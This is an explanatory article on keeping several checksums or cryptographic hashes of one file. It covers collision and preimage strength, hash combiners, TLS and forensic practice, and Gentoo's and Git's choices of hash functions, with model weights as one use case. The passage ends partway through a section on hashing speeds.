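# Storing several checksums or hashes of one file: what it adds to the integrity of data and AI models

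## What a digest shows, and the ways of combining several

A digest is a short value of fixed length that a program computes from the whole contents of a file. Publishers post digests beside downloads, archives keep them with stored recordings and documents, and software tools compare them before installing a package. They often record several digests for the same file, each from a different function, such as MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256. Digests also protect the weights of AI models, which are large files of numbers that training produces, and the datasets used in training. Whether the extra digests add any protection depends on what could go wrong with the file and who might want to tamper with it.

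### Computing and comparing

IASA's *Integrity and Checksums*, a guide for sound archives, describes how an archive checks a file for changes. The archive computes a value from the file and stores it with the data. When someone next opens the file, software computes the value again and compares it with the stored one.

A file that holds only the three letters "abc" has the MD5 digest 900150983cd24fb0d6963f7d28e17f72, one of the standard test values in Rosetta Code's *MD5 Native*. The digest has 32 hexadecimal digits of four bits each, or 128 bits in total. If a publisher posts the file with this digest and a faulty connection cuts the download off after the first letter, the downloader's tool computes the digest of "a", which is 0cc175b9c0f1b6a831c399e269772661, and reports a mismatch. The two digests have no visible relation to each other, although the files share their first letter. If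 the connection delivers nothing, the tool computes d41d8cd98f00b204e9800998ecf8427e, the MD5 digest of every empty file.

A mismatch between digests proves that the two files differ, but a match does not prove that they are identical. There are 2^128 possible MD5 digests and far more possible files, so some digests must belong to many files. A match is good evidence that the files are identical only if the digest used for comparison is genuine, another file is unlikely to share it by chance, and nobody could have made such a file on purpose.

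### Checksums and cryptographic hash functions

A checksum is a digest meant to detect accidental changes. The most familiar one, CRC32, treats the bits of a file as the coefficients of a polynomial, divides that polynomial by a fixed one and keeps the 32-bit remainder.

Comparing digests detects accidental damage very well. When a fault scrambles data thoroughly, the choice of function hardly matters, according to *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms* (Koopman, Driscoll and Hall, 2015), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Any check of k bits then misses the damage with probability 1/2^k. For 32 bits that is about 2.33 × 10^-10, or once in 4.3 billion cases.

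A k-bit digest misses a random change with odds of about 1/2^k, but a CRC does better when only a few bits flip, as tends to happen with ordinary noise. CRC32 catches every error that falls within a stretch of 32 bits. According to Koopman and colleagues, it also catches every case of one or two flipped bits in data of up to 4,294,967,292 bits, about 537 megabytes. A cryptographic hash function has no such guarantee, only the 1/2^k odds, but at 256 bits the chance of a miss is too small for the difference to matter in practice.

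A forger does not have to rely on chance. *Reversing CRC* (Stigge, Plötz and colleagues, 2006) presents working programs that alter a file so that it has any chosen CRC32. Adding four bytes at the end is enough, and another method makes the change at a position the user chooses. CRC32 is linear, meaning that, apart from some fixed constants, combining two inputs bit by bit combines their remainders in the same way. The programs can therefore find the needed bytes by solving an equation instead of searching. Stigge and colleagues had innocent uses in mind, such as firmware with a hard-wired checksum or a ZIP archive that contains itself, but a forger can use the same programs to get a changed file past a CRC32 check.

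A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, is designed to make such forgery infeasible. It mixes the bits so that an attacker has no usable equation to solve and, its designers hope, can do no better than guess.

### Preimages, second preimages and collisions

"Forgery" covers several different tasks, and they differ greatly in difficulty. Cryptographers distinguish them by what the attacker starts with:

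- A preimage is a file that produces a given digest, where the attacker starts with the digest alone.
- A second preimage is a different file with the same digest as a given file, which the attacker did not make.
- A collision is a pair of different files with the same digest, where the attacker may choose both.

In *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms*, a guideline from the US standards agency NIST, Dang (2012) measures resistance to each of these in bits. A function has N bits of strength against an attack that takes about 2^N operations. For a generic attack, in which the attacker knows no weakness in the function and simply tries files, the number of operations depends only on the length of the digest.

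To find a preimage, an attacker must match one digest out of 2^n possible digests. Each trial file matches it with probability 1/2^n, so the search takes about 2^n trials. Finding a second preimage takes about as many, because the attacker also has to match one digest, the given file's.

A collision takes far less computation to find, because any two files with the same digest will do. Among q files there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs, or roughly q²/2, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^n. The attacker can therefore expect a match once q²/2 reaches about 2^n, which happens when q is a little above 2^(n/2). The same reasoning explains the birthday paradox. Two people in a room of 23 probably share a birthday, because 23 people make 253 pairs and each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of matching.

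The attacker need not settle for two meaningless files, either. Someone who wants one harmless file and one harmful file can prepare about 2^(n/2) variants of each, differing in spacing or unused bytes, and look for a match between the two sets. For the three functions that publishers most often list, the generic costs are these:

| Function | Digest length | Collision | Preimage or second preimage |
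|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 128 bits | 2^64 | 2^128 |
| SHA-1 | 160 bits | 2^80 | 2^160 |
| SHA-256 | 256 bits | 2^128 | 2^256 |

A cluster that computed a trillion digests a second would take about seven months to compute 2^64 of them, about 38,000 years for 2^80, and around 10^19 years for 2^128.

The work a generic attack needs is only an upper limit on a hash function's strength. When Ronald Rivest published MD5 in the RFC Editor's *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm* in 1992, he could only conjecture that producing two messages with the same digest was infeasible. Cryptanalysts have since found collisions in both MD5 and SHA-1 with much less work than a generic attack needs, and NIST's *Hash Functions* page lists SHA-1's collision strength as below 80 bits.

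"Infeasible" can also be defined in several ways. In *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, Rogaway and Shrimpton give seven reasonable formal definitions of the three properties. The textbook claim that collision resistance guarantees second-preimage resistance holds under two of these definitions and fails under another. They also note that for any fixed hash function, colliding files exist, and so does a short program that prints a pair of them. SHA-256's collision resistance therefore depends on nobody knowing how to find that program. In practice, it is safe to assume that anyone who finds a second preimage has also found a collision, but a collision doesn't help an attacker match a file that someone else has already fixed.

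### How the common functions process a file

MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 all share one basic design, the iterated construction, also known as Merkle–Damgård after two of its inventors. At its core is a compression function f, which takes two inputs of fixed size, an internal state and a block of the file, and returns a new state. Joux, in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions*, sets out the steps:

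1. Pad the file with a single 1 bit, then as many 0 bits as necessary, then the length of the original file, and split the result into blocks M1, M2 and so on.
2. Set the state H0 to a constant that is part of the function's definition.
3. For each block in turn, compute the new state Hi = f(Hi−1, Mi).
4. Output the last state as the digest.

SHA-256 processes a file in 512-bit blocks and retains only a 256-bit state from the blocks already processed, however large the file. If two files of the same length reach the same state after some block and are identical after it, their digests are equal. An attacker who has found one collision can therefore append the same ending to both files and still have a collision.

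The construction also makes second preimages somewhat easier to find for large files. A file of L blocks passes through L internal states, and an attacker who finds a new beginning that leads to any one of them can copy the rest of the original from that point. Each attempt then has L chances in 2^n instead of one. The length in the padding was meant to prevent this, since the spliced file usually has the wrong number of blocks. Dinur's *On the Security of Concatenating Hash Functions* describes how John Kelsey and Bruce Schneier overcame this protection in 2005. Their attack first builds a set of beginnings of many different lengths that all lead to the same state, so the attacker can pick one with the right length. This reduces the work from 2^n to about 2^n/L.

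NIST accounts for this by giving SHA-256's second-preimage strength as 256 bits minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of blocks. A 16-gibibyte file of model weights has 2^28 blocks, which leaves 228 bits. Nobody will do 2^228 work, so the loss is harmless. By the same arithmetic, MD5 would drop to 100 bits on such a file, and 2^100 work is still far more than the 2^64 needed for a generic collision search. SHA-384 and the SHA-3 family, a later standard with a different internal design, lose nothing on long files because their internal state is larger than their digest.

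### Four threats

Dang rates a hash function's strength for an application by the weakest property the application needs, so the same function may be adequate for one use and useless for another. Hoffman and Schneier (2005), in *Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols*, stress the importance of knowing who chooses the data being hashed. Most of what can go wrong with files on a server falls into four situations.

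Accidental corruption is the mildest threat. It happens when a disk decays, a transfer stops early, or a memory chip flips a bit. Nobody is trying to defeat the check, so any of the functions above will almost certainly reveal the damage. Even CRC32 misses only about one in 4.3 billion random corruptions.

Suppose next that an honest publisher releases a file and its digest, and an outsider who controls a mirror site or a network connection wants to substitute an altered file but cannot change the digest. The original file is fixed before the attack begins, so the outsider needs a second preimage. Finding one with a generic attack takes 2^n hash computations, or slightly fewer for a long file.

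A dishonest publisher or outside contributor, however, can prepare two files in advance, one harmless and one harmful, with the same digest. Reviewers inspect the harmless file and record its digest as approved, and the attacker later serves the harmful one to users. Their tools correctly report a match, so the review does not protect them. This attack requires only a collision, which takes about 2^(n/2) hash computations to find for an n-bit digest by a generic method, or far fewer if the function has known weaknesses.

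Published guidance sometimes confuses collisions with second preimages. IASA warns that an intruder could replace an archived file with meaningless data that has the same MD5 digest. If the archive made the file itself, the intruder would need a second preimage, but the practical attacks on MD5 produce collisions. The advice to avoid MD5 where security matters is still sound, because archives also take in files made by others.

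An attacker may be able to replace the digest as well as the file. If both are on the same web server, anyone who breaks into it can upload a harmful file, compute its digest and post that in place of the old one. SHA-256 offers no more protection against this than CRC32, because the attacker doesn't need to break the hash function. It helps to have a separate reason to trust the digest, such as a copy obtained through another channel or a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and others can check with the matching public key.

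### Ways of combining digests

The simplest arrangement is a list of separate digests of a file M, such as F(M) and G(M), where F and G are two hash functions. Many download pages do this. The list does not specify the verification rule, which is how software should use the digests. One program may require every digest to match, another may accept the file if any one matches, and a third may check only the strongest.

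Concatenation joins the two digests end to end into one longer value, F(M)‖G(M), so both parts must match. Concatenating MD5 and SHA-256 digests, for example, gives a 384-bit value. A list of separate digests is equivalent if the software requires all of them to match. Joux, who calls the construction cascading, mentions that the encryption program PGP once used a version called SHA-1x, which computed SHA-1 twice with different starting constants.

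In nesting, G(F(M)), the outer function processes only the inner function's digest, never the file itself. Joux also discusses a related construction from a textbook by Schneier, F(M)‖G(F(M)‖M), in which G processes the first digest and the file together and the final value contains both results.

XOR compares two digests of equal length bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree. The result, F(M) ⊕ G(M), is the same length as each digest.

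A hash over a list of hashes usually serves a different purpose, which is to cover many files at once. The publisher writes a manifest listing each file of a model or dataset with its digest, then computes a digest of the manifest. Barring a collision or second preimage, a change to any file changes its digest in the manifest, and therefore the digest of the manifest itself. The same method works for one very large file cut into pieces, and repeating it in layers produces a Merkle tree.

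Practitioners disagree about how many digests a file should have. Some favor several because they add protection for little effort, since a forger would have to defeat every function at once. Others think one strong hash such as SHA-256 is enough, and that more digests add work and room for error without useful protection. Still others think signing the digest matters more than the number of digests, since whoever can replace one unsigned digest can usually replace them all.

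## The case for storing several digests

The case for storing several digests starts from the fact that nobody has proved SHA-256 or any other common hash function secure. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Forensic Use of Hash Values and Associated Hash Algorithms* (2018) considers it reasonable to assume these functions are secure until someone finds evidence against it, and tells examiners to expect to change functions from time to time. A publisher who records two digests doesn't have to predict which function will fail first. Supporters see the second digest, which takes up a few dozen bytes, as insurance against such a failure.

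### The robustness proof

Suppose a downloader's software requires two digests to match, one from a function F and one from a function G. An attacker who wants to fool it with a collision needs two different files, M and M′, that collide under both functions, so that F(M) = F(M′) and G(M) = G(M′).

Two files that collide under a pair of hash functions also collide under each function separately. If collisions are infeasible to find for at least one of the functions, they are therefore infeasible to find for the pair. Pietrzak's *Non-Trivial Black-Box Combiners for Collision-Resistant Hash-Functions don't Exist* gives this pairing as the simplest robust combiner, meaning a construction from several hash functions that stays secure as long as at least one of them is secure. The same reasoning covers second preimages, since a different file that matches both digests of a given original also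 matches each one separately.

The proof holds even if F and G are related or identical. If G is a bad function, or a copy of F, the second digest adds no security but does not reduce it. With MD5 and SHA-256, the attacker still has to find a SHA-256 collision, however weak MD5 has become.

Hugo Krawczyk (1996) wrote on the mailing list where engineers were designing the TLS protocol that a signature on both the SHA and MD5 digests of some data cannot be weaker than a signature on the SHA digest alone. This guarantee depends on keeping the two digests side by side. In the same message, he warned against having MD5 process the output of SHA inside a keyed construction called HMAC. A failure of either function can then invalidate the argument that the construction is secure, so the result is only as good as the weaker of the two.

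Pietrzak compares combiners to a door with several different locks. Two locks don't necessarily double the burglar's work, but one may turn out to be much harder to pick than the other. Similarly, the proof shows that an attacker must do at least as much work as breaking the stronger function takes. It doesn't show how much more work, if any, is needed.

### Why the combined digest has to be long

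Two 256-bit digests take up 512 bits, and for practical purposes no other way of combining the two hash functions gives the same guarantee in less space. Boneh and Boyen (2006), in *On the impossibility of efficiently combining collision resistant hash functions*, proved that a secure combiner that evaluates each function once cannot have a shorter output than concatenation. Pietrzak extended the result in 2007 to combiners that call the functions many times. Both results concern black-box combiners, which use the functions only by giving them inputs and reading their outputs.

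Pietrzak's proof relies on comparing two probabilities. Let F and G be random functions with v-bit outputs, let the combiner's output have n bits, and pick two messages at random.

1. The two messages collide under the combiner with probability of at least roughly 1/2^n.
2. While the combiner processes them, it may happen to give F two different inputs with the same output. The probability of this is about 1/2^v, multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of calls. The same holds for G, so the probability of a collision inside both functions is about 1/2^(2v), again multiplied by such a factor.
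3. If n is well below 2v, the first probability is larger than the second. Some collisions of the combiner must then occur without a collision inside at least one of the functions.

In such a case the combiner is broken although one of its functions may still be sound, so it is not robust. For two functions with v-bit outputs and a total of q calls, the theorem requires an output of at least 2(v − 2 log₂(2q)) − 3 bits. With 256-bit functions and about a million calls, the minimum is 425 bits, which saves at most 87 of the 512 bits needed to store both digests.

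This result covered only combiners whose security proof turns one collision of the combiner directly into collisions for both functions. In 2008, Pietrzak's *Compression from Collisions, or why CRHF Combiners have a Long Output* allowed the proof to use as many collisions of the combiner as it needs, and arrived at nearly the same limit. The limit is close to the best possible, because Ran Canetti and colleagues had already shown how to shorten a digest by a few bits. Their method fixes a prefix of Δ bits, uses only inputs whose digests begin with that prefix, and drops the prefix from the result. The work grows as 2^Δ, or about a millionfold for 20 bits.

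Storing a second digest takes little extra space. A 256-bit digest is 32 bytes, or 64 characters in hexadecimal, while the file itself may run to many gigabytes. A manifest of a thousand files grows by about 64 kilobytes of text. Pietrzak regards the doubled digest length as a serious drawback, and it is for some uses. For example, a signature scheme that has to accept a longer digest may need slower public-key operations.

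### A shorter combination with random salts

XOR would keep the combined value at v bits, but plain XOR is not robust. If F and G are the same function, F(M) ⊕ G(M) is all zeros for every file, so all files collide. *Random Oracle Combiners* (Dodis, Ferguson and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to repair this.

They imagine a software company that trusts its own hash function h1 and has a large customer whose government requires a different function, h2. The company wants a combination that is safe if either function is good, even if whoever designed the other one meant harm. It also wants more than collision resistance. The combination should behave like a random oracle, an idealized function that gives an independent random output for every new input. The construction is

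C(M) = h1(M, Z1) ⊕ h2(M, Z2),

where Z1 and Z2 are random strings, known as salts. They can be public, but someone must draw them after both functions are fixed.

Dodis and colleagues prove that no combiner without such randomness can meet their goal. The designer of a malicious h2 could compute the combiner's output for a particular message in advance, and keep adjusting h2 until the first bit of that output is, say, zero. Choosing the salts after h2 is fixed prevents this because the designer cannot know which inputs to target.

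The salts also have to be long, so each is slightly longer than the message. If Z1 could fit inside the message, an attacker could put it there, and a malicious h2 could read it, compute h1(M, Z1) and return a value that cancels it.

The result does not contradict Boneh and Boyen or Pietrzak, because it starts from a stronger assumption. They assume only that one function is collision-resistant, whereas Dodis and colleagues assume that one function is a random oracle. For iterated functions like SHA-256, the position of the salts also matters. If the salts come before the message, the construction fails, because each function compresses its salt into a short internal state that an attacker can copy into the message. For salts placed after the message, Dodis and colleagues prove collision resistance but leave open whether the construction has the full random-oracle property.

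For large files, the scheme is much less practical than storing another 32 bytes. Each function has to process input about twice as long as the message, and anyone who checks a 16-gibibyte file of model weights would need two salts that are each longer than the file.

### The designers of TLS

Protocol engineers used combiners before theorists studied them. TLS 1.0, an early version of the protocol that secures web connections, uses MD5 and SHA-1 together wherever possible so that "non-catastrophic flaws in one algorithm will not break the overall protocol" (Dierks and Allen, 1999, *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0*).

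The clearest example is how TLS 1.0 derives encryption keys. The browser and the server share a secret, which the protocol splits into two halves. It uses one half as the key for a generator built on MD5 and the other as the key for a generator built on SHA-1, then XORs the two streams. XOR fails for public files, but it is safe here because each generator has its own secret key, so an attacker who can predict the MD5 stream still has to predict the SHA-1 stream.

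Fischlin, Lehmann and Wagner (2010), in *Hash Function Combiners in TLS and SSL*, later confirmed the designers' reasoning by proving that the derived keys look random if the compression function inside at least one of the two hash functions is a good source of pseudorandom values. SSL, the predecessor of TLS, also used MD5 and SHA-1, but it nested them and gave both the same key. Fischlin and colleagues show that this arrangement can be insecure even when both functions are secure on their own. Like Krawczyk's warning, this result is a reason to check how a system combines two functions before assuming it has the strength of either.

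### Digital forensics

Forensic examiners copy a suspect's disk and must later convince a court that the copy is unchanged. Many record both an MD5 and a SHA-1 digest of the evidence. *MD5 collisions and the impact on computer forensics* (Thompson, 2005) appeared shortly after cryptographers published the first MD5 collisions. Thompson, who worked for the forensic software company AccessData, thought MD5 was still adequate for evidence but called hashing with both MD5 and a second function such as SHA-1 or SHA-256 "always a good idea".

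Examiners store several digests partly to persuade a court that the evidence is sound. *The Impact of MD5 File Hash Collisions On Digital Forensic Imaging* (Kessler, 2016) describes a trial in which the prosecution presents illegal images with their MD5 digests, and the defense responds with holiday photographs that have the same digests. Even if the original disk settles the matter, the jury may begin to doubt the evidence. In *SHA-1 SHA-256 SHA-512??*, a practitioner posting as markg43 gives the usual reply that an opponent would have to break both functions on the same file. He adds that his software produces both digests automatically, which probably explains much of the practice.

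Two known collisions show how a second digest can reveal a swapped file. Kessler used two 128-byte files that differ in six bits and share an MD5 digest. Their SHA-1 digests differ, so an examiner who records both would notice a swap. David Rosenthal (2017), in *SHA1 is dead*, examined the first published pair of PDF files that share a SHA-1 digest and found that their MD5 digests differ. Whoever made each pair was attacking only one function, so the examples show that a second digest stops an attacker who ignores it but give little evidence about one who tries to match both.

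Kessler also placed the first file on a small USB drive, replaced it with the second, and found that the MD5 digest of the whole drive changed. He concluded that file collisions are no threat to disk images, but the experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion. The two files collide only when MD5 starts hashing them from its standard initial state, and when it hashes a disk image, it is in a different state by the time it reaches the file. An attacker who knew the earlier contents of the drive could compute a colliding pair for that state instead.

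Forensic bodies insist less on two digests than individual examiners do. The *Position on the Use of MD5 and SHA1 Hash Algorithms* from SWGDE, a working group on digital evidence, accepts either function for integrity checks if examiners store the digest securely, but urges a move to SHA-2 or SHA-3. The Netherlands Forensic Institute also considers MD5 and SHA-1 usable, because a forger trying to match existing evidence needs a second preimage, which is a different file with the same digest.

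The institute does see one exception in theory. Investigators keep lists of digests of irrelevant files so that they can skip those files. Someone with two files that share a digest, one harmless and one incriminating, could get the harmless file listed so that investigators would skip the incriminating one too. The institute's remedy is to list only files from trusted sources. Requiring two digests to match would also make the attack harder.

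The risk that two different files will share a digest by chance is not a good reason to store a second one. Mead (2006), in *Unique File Identification in the National Software Reference Library*, looked for such matches in NIST's large collection of digests of known software and found none for either MD5 or SHA-1.

### Archives and Software Heritage

Software Heritage, an archive of publicly available source code, stores several digests for every file. In *Preserving the global software heritage*, a developer posting as zack (2016) explained why on behalf of the project. Its database then held a SHA-1 digest, a SHA-256 digest and the version-control system Git's variant of SHA-1, which adds a short header to the file before hashing it. The archive compared all three to catch a collision in any one of them. He considered SHA-1 still good enough for the job but expected the project to abandon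 it eventually. The project's code now computes four digests by default, adding BLAKE2s-256, a function from outside the SHA family.

The Software Heritage archive keeps only one copy of each distinct file, so its software has to check whether a new file is already there. Its developers found code, not yet in production, that checked only the SHA-1 digest and ignored the others. If two different files had the same SHA-1 digest, the software would have treated the second as a duplicate and never saved it, a danger that a download page does not face. The developers' rule is to compare all the digests at once.

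### Outliving an algorithm

The most practical reason to store several digests is that records last longer than hash functions and organizations upgrade at different times. The Netherlands Forensic Institute moved to SHA-256 in 2010, but eight years later it was still checking MD5 and SHA-1 digests from police and other partners, partly because of the partners' software. FotoForensics' *File Digest*, a tutorial for image analysts, notes that two laboratories may prefer different newer functions but probably both support MD5 and SHA-1. Listing a file with both an old and a new digest lets organizations check it whether or not they have upgraded.

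A missing digest can be hard to add later. NIST published a table that matches SHA-1 digests from its software library with SHA-256 digests of the same files. The table has 16,801,737 rows but does not cover every SHA-1 digest in that release of the library. An investigator who has only an unmatched SHA-1 digest must find the original file before computing another digest.

Recording both digests early also improves security. Suppose an archive stores only SHA-1 digests, then learns that SHA-1 is broken and computes SHA-256 digests for its whole collection. If a depositor has already replaced a file with another that has the same SHA-1 digest, the file passes the old check and the archive computes a SHA-256 digest of the wrong file. An archive that recorded both digests on the day of deposit would detect the replacement because the SHA-256 digests would differ.

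Rosenthal, who works on the LOCKSS preservation system for libraries, notes that an archive should ideally rehash its files with a new function before anyone can create collisions for the old one, but it cannot know what attackers can do in secret. He advises archives to keep the old digests after changing functions and to continue verifying them, because it is much harder to match both digests than just one. He says keeping the old digests without checking them is pointless. LOCKSS itself instead relies on hashing each copy together with fresh random data when its computers compare copies, so two files prepared in advance to collide will no longer do so.

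### Locating errors

When a file's only digest fails to match, the file may have changed, the stored digest may have changed, or both, as Rosenthal notes. A second digest helps distinguish these cases, because accidental damage to the file would almost certainly make both digests fail to match. If only one fails, the fault is most likely in a stored digest or the software that computes it.

| SHA-256 | MD5 | Likely explanation |
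|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | The file is unchanged, unless someone replaced both digests |
| Match | Mismatch | A wrong MD5 entry or a faulty MD5 program |
| Mismatch | Match | A wrong SHA-256 entry, or a deliberate MD5 collision |
| Mismatch | Mismatch | A damaged or wrong file, or an outdated record |

If a file matches its published MD5 digest but not its SHA-256 digest, the user should reject it until the publisher explains the difference, because the user can't tell a clerical error from an attack. A second digest won't reveal that the publisher hashed the wrong file, because both digests will match that file.

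### The belief that strengths multiply

Some supporters have claimed far more than the robustness proof supports. On the security mailing list Bugtraq, Cordover (2005) supposed that breaking MD5 takes 2^50 work and breaking SHA-1 takes 2^65. He reasoned that if the two functions worked in entirely different ways, breaking both together would take about 2^115, the product of the two. Thompson instead added the digest lengths and credited the pair with an "effective uniqueness" of 288 bits.

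The addition is reasonable for accidents, since a random file that matches one digest is no more likely to match the other, but an attacker does not choose files at random. In Cordover's example, the proof guarantees only the larger amount of work, 2^65. The other factor of 2^50 depends on the assumption that attacking one function does not help in attacking the other. A later section examines that assumption in light of Joux's attack on iterated hash functions.

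## The case for one strong hash

No published attack finds collisions in the full SHA-256 function with meaningfully less work than the generic 2^128 operations, which is far more than anyone can perform. People who favor a single hash argue that an attacker won't try to break the function, because it is far easier to steal a signing key, break into the server that publishes the digest, or exploit a flaw in the program that loads the file. A second digest stops none of these attacks, so these people would rather put the effort into securing the key, the server and the loading code.

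Advocates of a single strong hash see even less reason to add a weak digest to a strong one. An MD5 digest beside a SHA-256 digest adds nothing if both must match, and if a tool checks only the MD5 digest, an MD5 collision is enough to defeat the check. By 2006, an ordinary computer could find such a collision in 17 seconds. If a publisher lists only the SHA-256 digest, tools can't check a published MD5 digest instead.

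### Gentoo's manifests

The developers of Gentoo, a Linux distribution whose users mostly compile software from source code, have argued about this for more than a decade. Gentoo's package manager, Portage, downloads source archives and compares each with a manifest that gives its size and digests. The set of digests has changed several times:

| Period | Digests in new manifest entries |
|---|---|
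| 2005 | One function |
| 2008 | SHA-1, SHA-256, RIPEMD-160 |
| From July 2012 | SHA-256, SHA-512, Whirlpool |
| From November 2017 | BLAKE2b, SHA-512 |

According to Gentoo's *GLEP 44*, one of the project's numbered policy documents, the developers used only one hash function when they designed the present manifest format but expected that to change soon. Three years later the manifests had three digests per file, and Johnson (2008), in *Manifest2 hash policies and security implications*, asked what they were for. Citing Joux's work on iterated hash functions, he argued that a set of digests is only as strong as its strongest member. He called the common view that several digests add some security, even if nobody could prove how much, "completely and utterly wrong", though he had once shared it.

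Johnson's recommendations were less drastic than his argument. He wanted to remove SHA-1 and RIPEMD-160 immediately, since they had no advantage over SHA-256, but he also wanted to add SHA-512 and Whirlpool, a function from another family. He expected every function then in use to be broken before long, and Gentoo could retire a broken function without an emergency if it had digests from several families. He proposed removing SHA-256 once most installations supported SHA-512.

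Johnson (2010) justified dropping RIPEMD-160 by saying it was broken, but the collisions he relied on were for an older function, RIPEMD. His reason was therefore wrong, though the RIPEMD-160 digest was still redundant alongside SHA-256.

Gentoo made the switch on July 4, 2012, but nobody carried out the last step, and SHA-256 stayed for another five years. In April 2017, Górny proposed another set of three hashes in *New Manifest hashes and how to enable them*, with SHA3-512 in place of SHA-256. By October, in *Manifest2 hashes, take n+1-th* (Górny, 2017), he wanted only SHA-512 and SHA3-512. He reasoned that two functions were enough insurance if their designs differed. SHA-256 and SHA-512 are so alike that a weakness in one would probably affect the other.

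Hanno Böck, another Gentoo developer, responded by proposing SHA-512 alone. During the debate, Górny replaced SHA3-512 with the faster BLAKE2b and agreed that one hash would be fine in the long run. He now saw the second hash as useful during the transition, and his plan for the switch ended with BLAKE2b alone.

Gentoo Council (2017), the project's elected leadership, approved BLAKE2b and SHA-512 by seven votes to none. It declined to set a date for removing SHA-512 and left that to a later vote. Under the schedule Górny announced, new entries used both hashes from November 21, 2017, while old entries kept their three digests until someone updated them. In February 2018, Gentoo required BLAKE2b for every entry.

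Gentoo kept SHA-512 after the later vote. In *Remove SHA512 hash from Manifests*, Górny (2021) suggested removing it, calling the change a cleanup and saying he had no strong arguments either way. Thomas Deutschmann objected that Gentoo should always keep two competing functions in case one failed. The Gentoo Council took no action in May 2021. Górny tried again in July with *Removing SHA512 hash from Manifests*, where he described the benefits of both dropping and keeping the second hash as negligible. He gave up in August after negative replies. The current manifest standard, *GLEP 74* (Górny, Johnson and Müller, 2017), still recommended both functions when it was last revised in October 2022.

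### The hash behind the signature

The most careful argument for a single hash came in April 2022 from Jason Donenfeld, the author of the WireGuard VPN software. Donenfeld's *proposal* (2022) starts from the way Gentoo protects its manifests. One top-level manifest lists the digests of the others, and Gentoo signs it. The signature covers a SHA-512 digest of the text, so an attacker who can substitute another text with the same SHA-512 digest can replace every digest listed below it, BLAKE2b ones included. Donenfeld compared three arrangements:

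| Digests in the manifests | If SHA-512 fails | If BLAKE2b fails |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-512 and BLAKE2b | Insecure | Secure |
| SHA-512 only | Insecure | Secure |
| BLAKE2b only | Insecure | Insecure |

On this analysis, a second digest adds nothing, and the best single hash function is the one the signature already uses. People easily overlook this. The Gentoo Wiki's *Repository format/package/Manifest* page, for example, shows a signed manifest that has RIPEMD-160, SHA-1 and SHA-256 digests for every file but whose signature covers a SHA-1 digest.

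The table is right about second preimages but too pessimistic about collisions. If someone learned to find SHA-512 collisions, a program's author could get a harmless archive into the manifest and later swap in a harmful one with the same digest, without changing the signed text. Portage would accept the harmful archive if it checked only SHA-512, but a BLAKE2b digest would expose the swap. Johnson asked in the same discussion whether an attack might work against a manifest entry but not the signature. Donenfeld agreed that attackers can do more when they control more of the input, but he wouldn't base a security analysis on that.

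The second digest therefore protects Gentoo against one kind of failure. How much this matters depends on how likely anyone is to find SHA-512 collisions, which takes 2^256 operations by generic methods. Ulrich Müller, who wanted to keep both digests, thought the hash function was the smallest concern because, as he understood it, the secret signing key was on a machine connected to the network.

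Gentoo's record supports the complaint about misplaced effort. During the 2017 debate, Böck and Kristian Fiskerstrand pointed out that most users received the manifests without a signature that Portage could check, so the choice of digests hardly mattered. Signed top-level manifests fixed that for one of the two ways of downloading the package tree. Portage did not check signatures by default for the other, Git, until version 3.0.70, as Schmaus (2025) announced in *Portage to verify git-synced ::gentoo per default*. Meanwhile, Gentoo's precompiled packages used MD5 and SHA-1. Medico (2017) asked for better hash functions for these packages, and the request was still open in June 2024.

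### More functions, more code

Böck objected to a second hash mainly because it adds complexity. He worried less about a broken hash function than about a bug that would cause Portage to check no digest at all in some situation. Every option for choosing among digests makes such a bug more likely. He noted that signatures in current TLS, the encryption program GPG and the messaging app Signal each rely on a single hash.

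Johnson had argued in that debate for three digests, so that two could outvote a third if a program computed it wrongly. He listed three bugs from Gentoo's past:

- In 2006 a library computed wrong RIPEMD-160 digests on some 64-bit machines.
- In 2009 another library crashed or returned garbage for Whirlpool.
- In 2012 Portage's own Whirlpool code gave wrong results.

All three bugs were in functions that Gentoo carried as extras, so they support Böck's argument more than Johnson's. Johnson also remembered a bug that affected the whole SHA-2 family on one type of processor, but couldn't find the report. Böck proposed testing each function against known digests before relying on it. Górny asked how anyone would tell a bug in one function from a successful attack on the other two, and Johnson withdrew the suggestion to use three functions.

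### Git's hardened SHA-1

Git, which most software projects use, still identifies each stored file, directory and commit by a single SHA-1 digest, even though SHA-1 is broken. After researchers published the first SHA-1 collision in February 2017, Git's developers adopted a version of SHA-1 by Marc Stevens and Dan Shumow that detects files made with the known attacks.

The known attacks produce pairs of blocks that differ in one of a few patterns. For each block it processes, the hardened function computes what the other block would have been under each pattern and checks whether the two would lead to the same internal state. If they would, Git stops with an error. The check needs only one of the two colliding files, and ordinary files keep their usual SHA-1 digests, so existing repositories continue to work.

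Collision detection gives Git some of the protection of a second digest without storing one, but it catches only the kinds of attack its designers knew about. A SHA-256 digest recorded alongside the SHA-1 digest would also reveal a collision made by a new method.

Git's permanent solution is to replace SHA-1 with SHA-256, but the move has been slow. Git gained experimental support for SHA-256 repositories in 2020 and dropped the experimental label in 2023. Its developers chose SHA-256 as the default for new repositories from version 3.0. Existing repositories stay on SHA-1 until their owners convert them. Each commit contains the digests of its files and of the commits before it, so conversion changes every commit's name, and old signatures no longer match the converted commits. Hosting services and other tools also have to support the new format.

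In 2026, much of the world's source code still depends on hardened SHA-1, including Gentoo's package tree when users download it through Git. Rich Freeman pointed out in the 2022 discussion that security for these users fails if either SHA-512 or hardened SHA-1 fails.

### Hashing a one-terabyte checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and the largest take up a terabyte or more. Computing an additional digest of a file that size can take noticeable time.

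Müller and Górny timed several hash functions in 2021 while discussing whether to drop SHA-512. On his Intel i7-8550U laptop, Müller used a Python benchmark to hash the Emacs editor's source archive, which is about 44 megabytes. It took 0.054 seconds with BLAKE2b, 0.072 with SHA-512 and 0.247 with SHA3-512, or roughly 810, 610 and 180 megabytes a second. Górny found similar ratios on an AMD Ryzen 5 3600, where hashing the much larger archive of the Chromium browser took 1.5, 1.7 and 5.4 seconds respectively.

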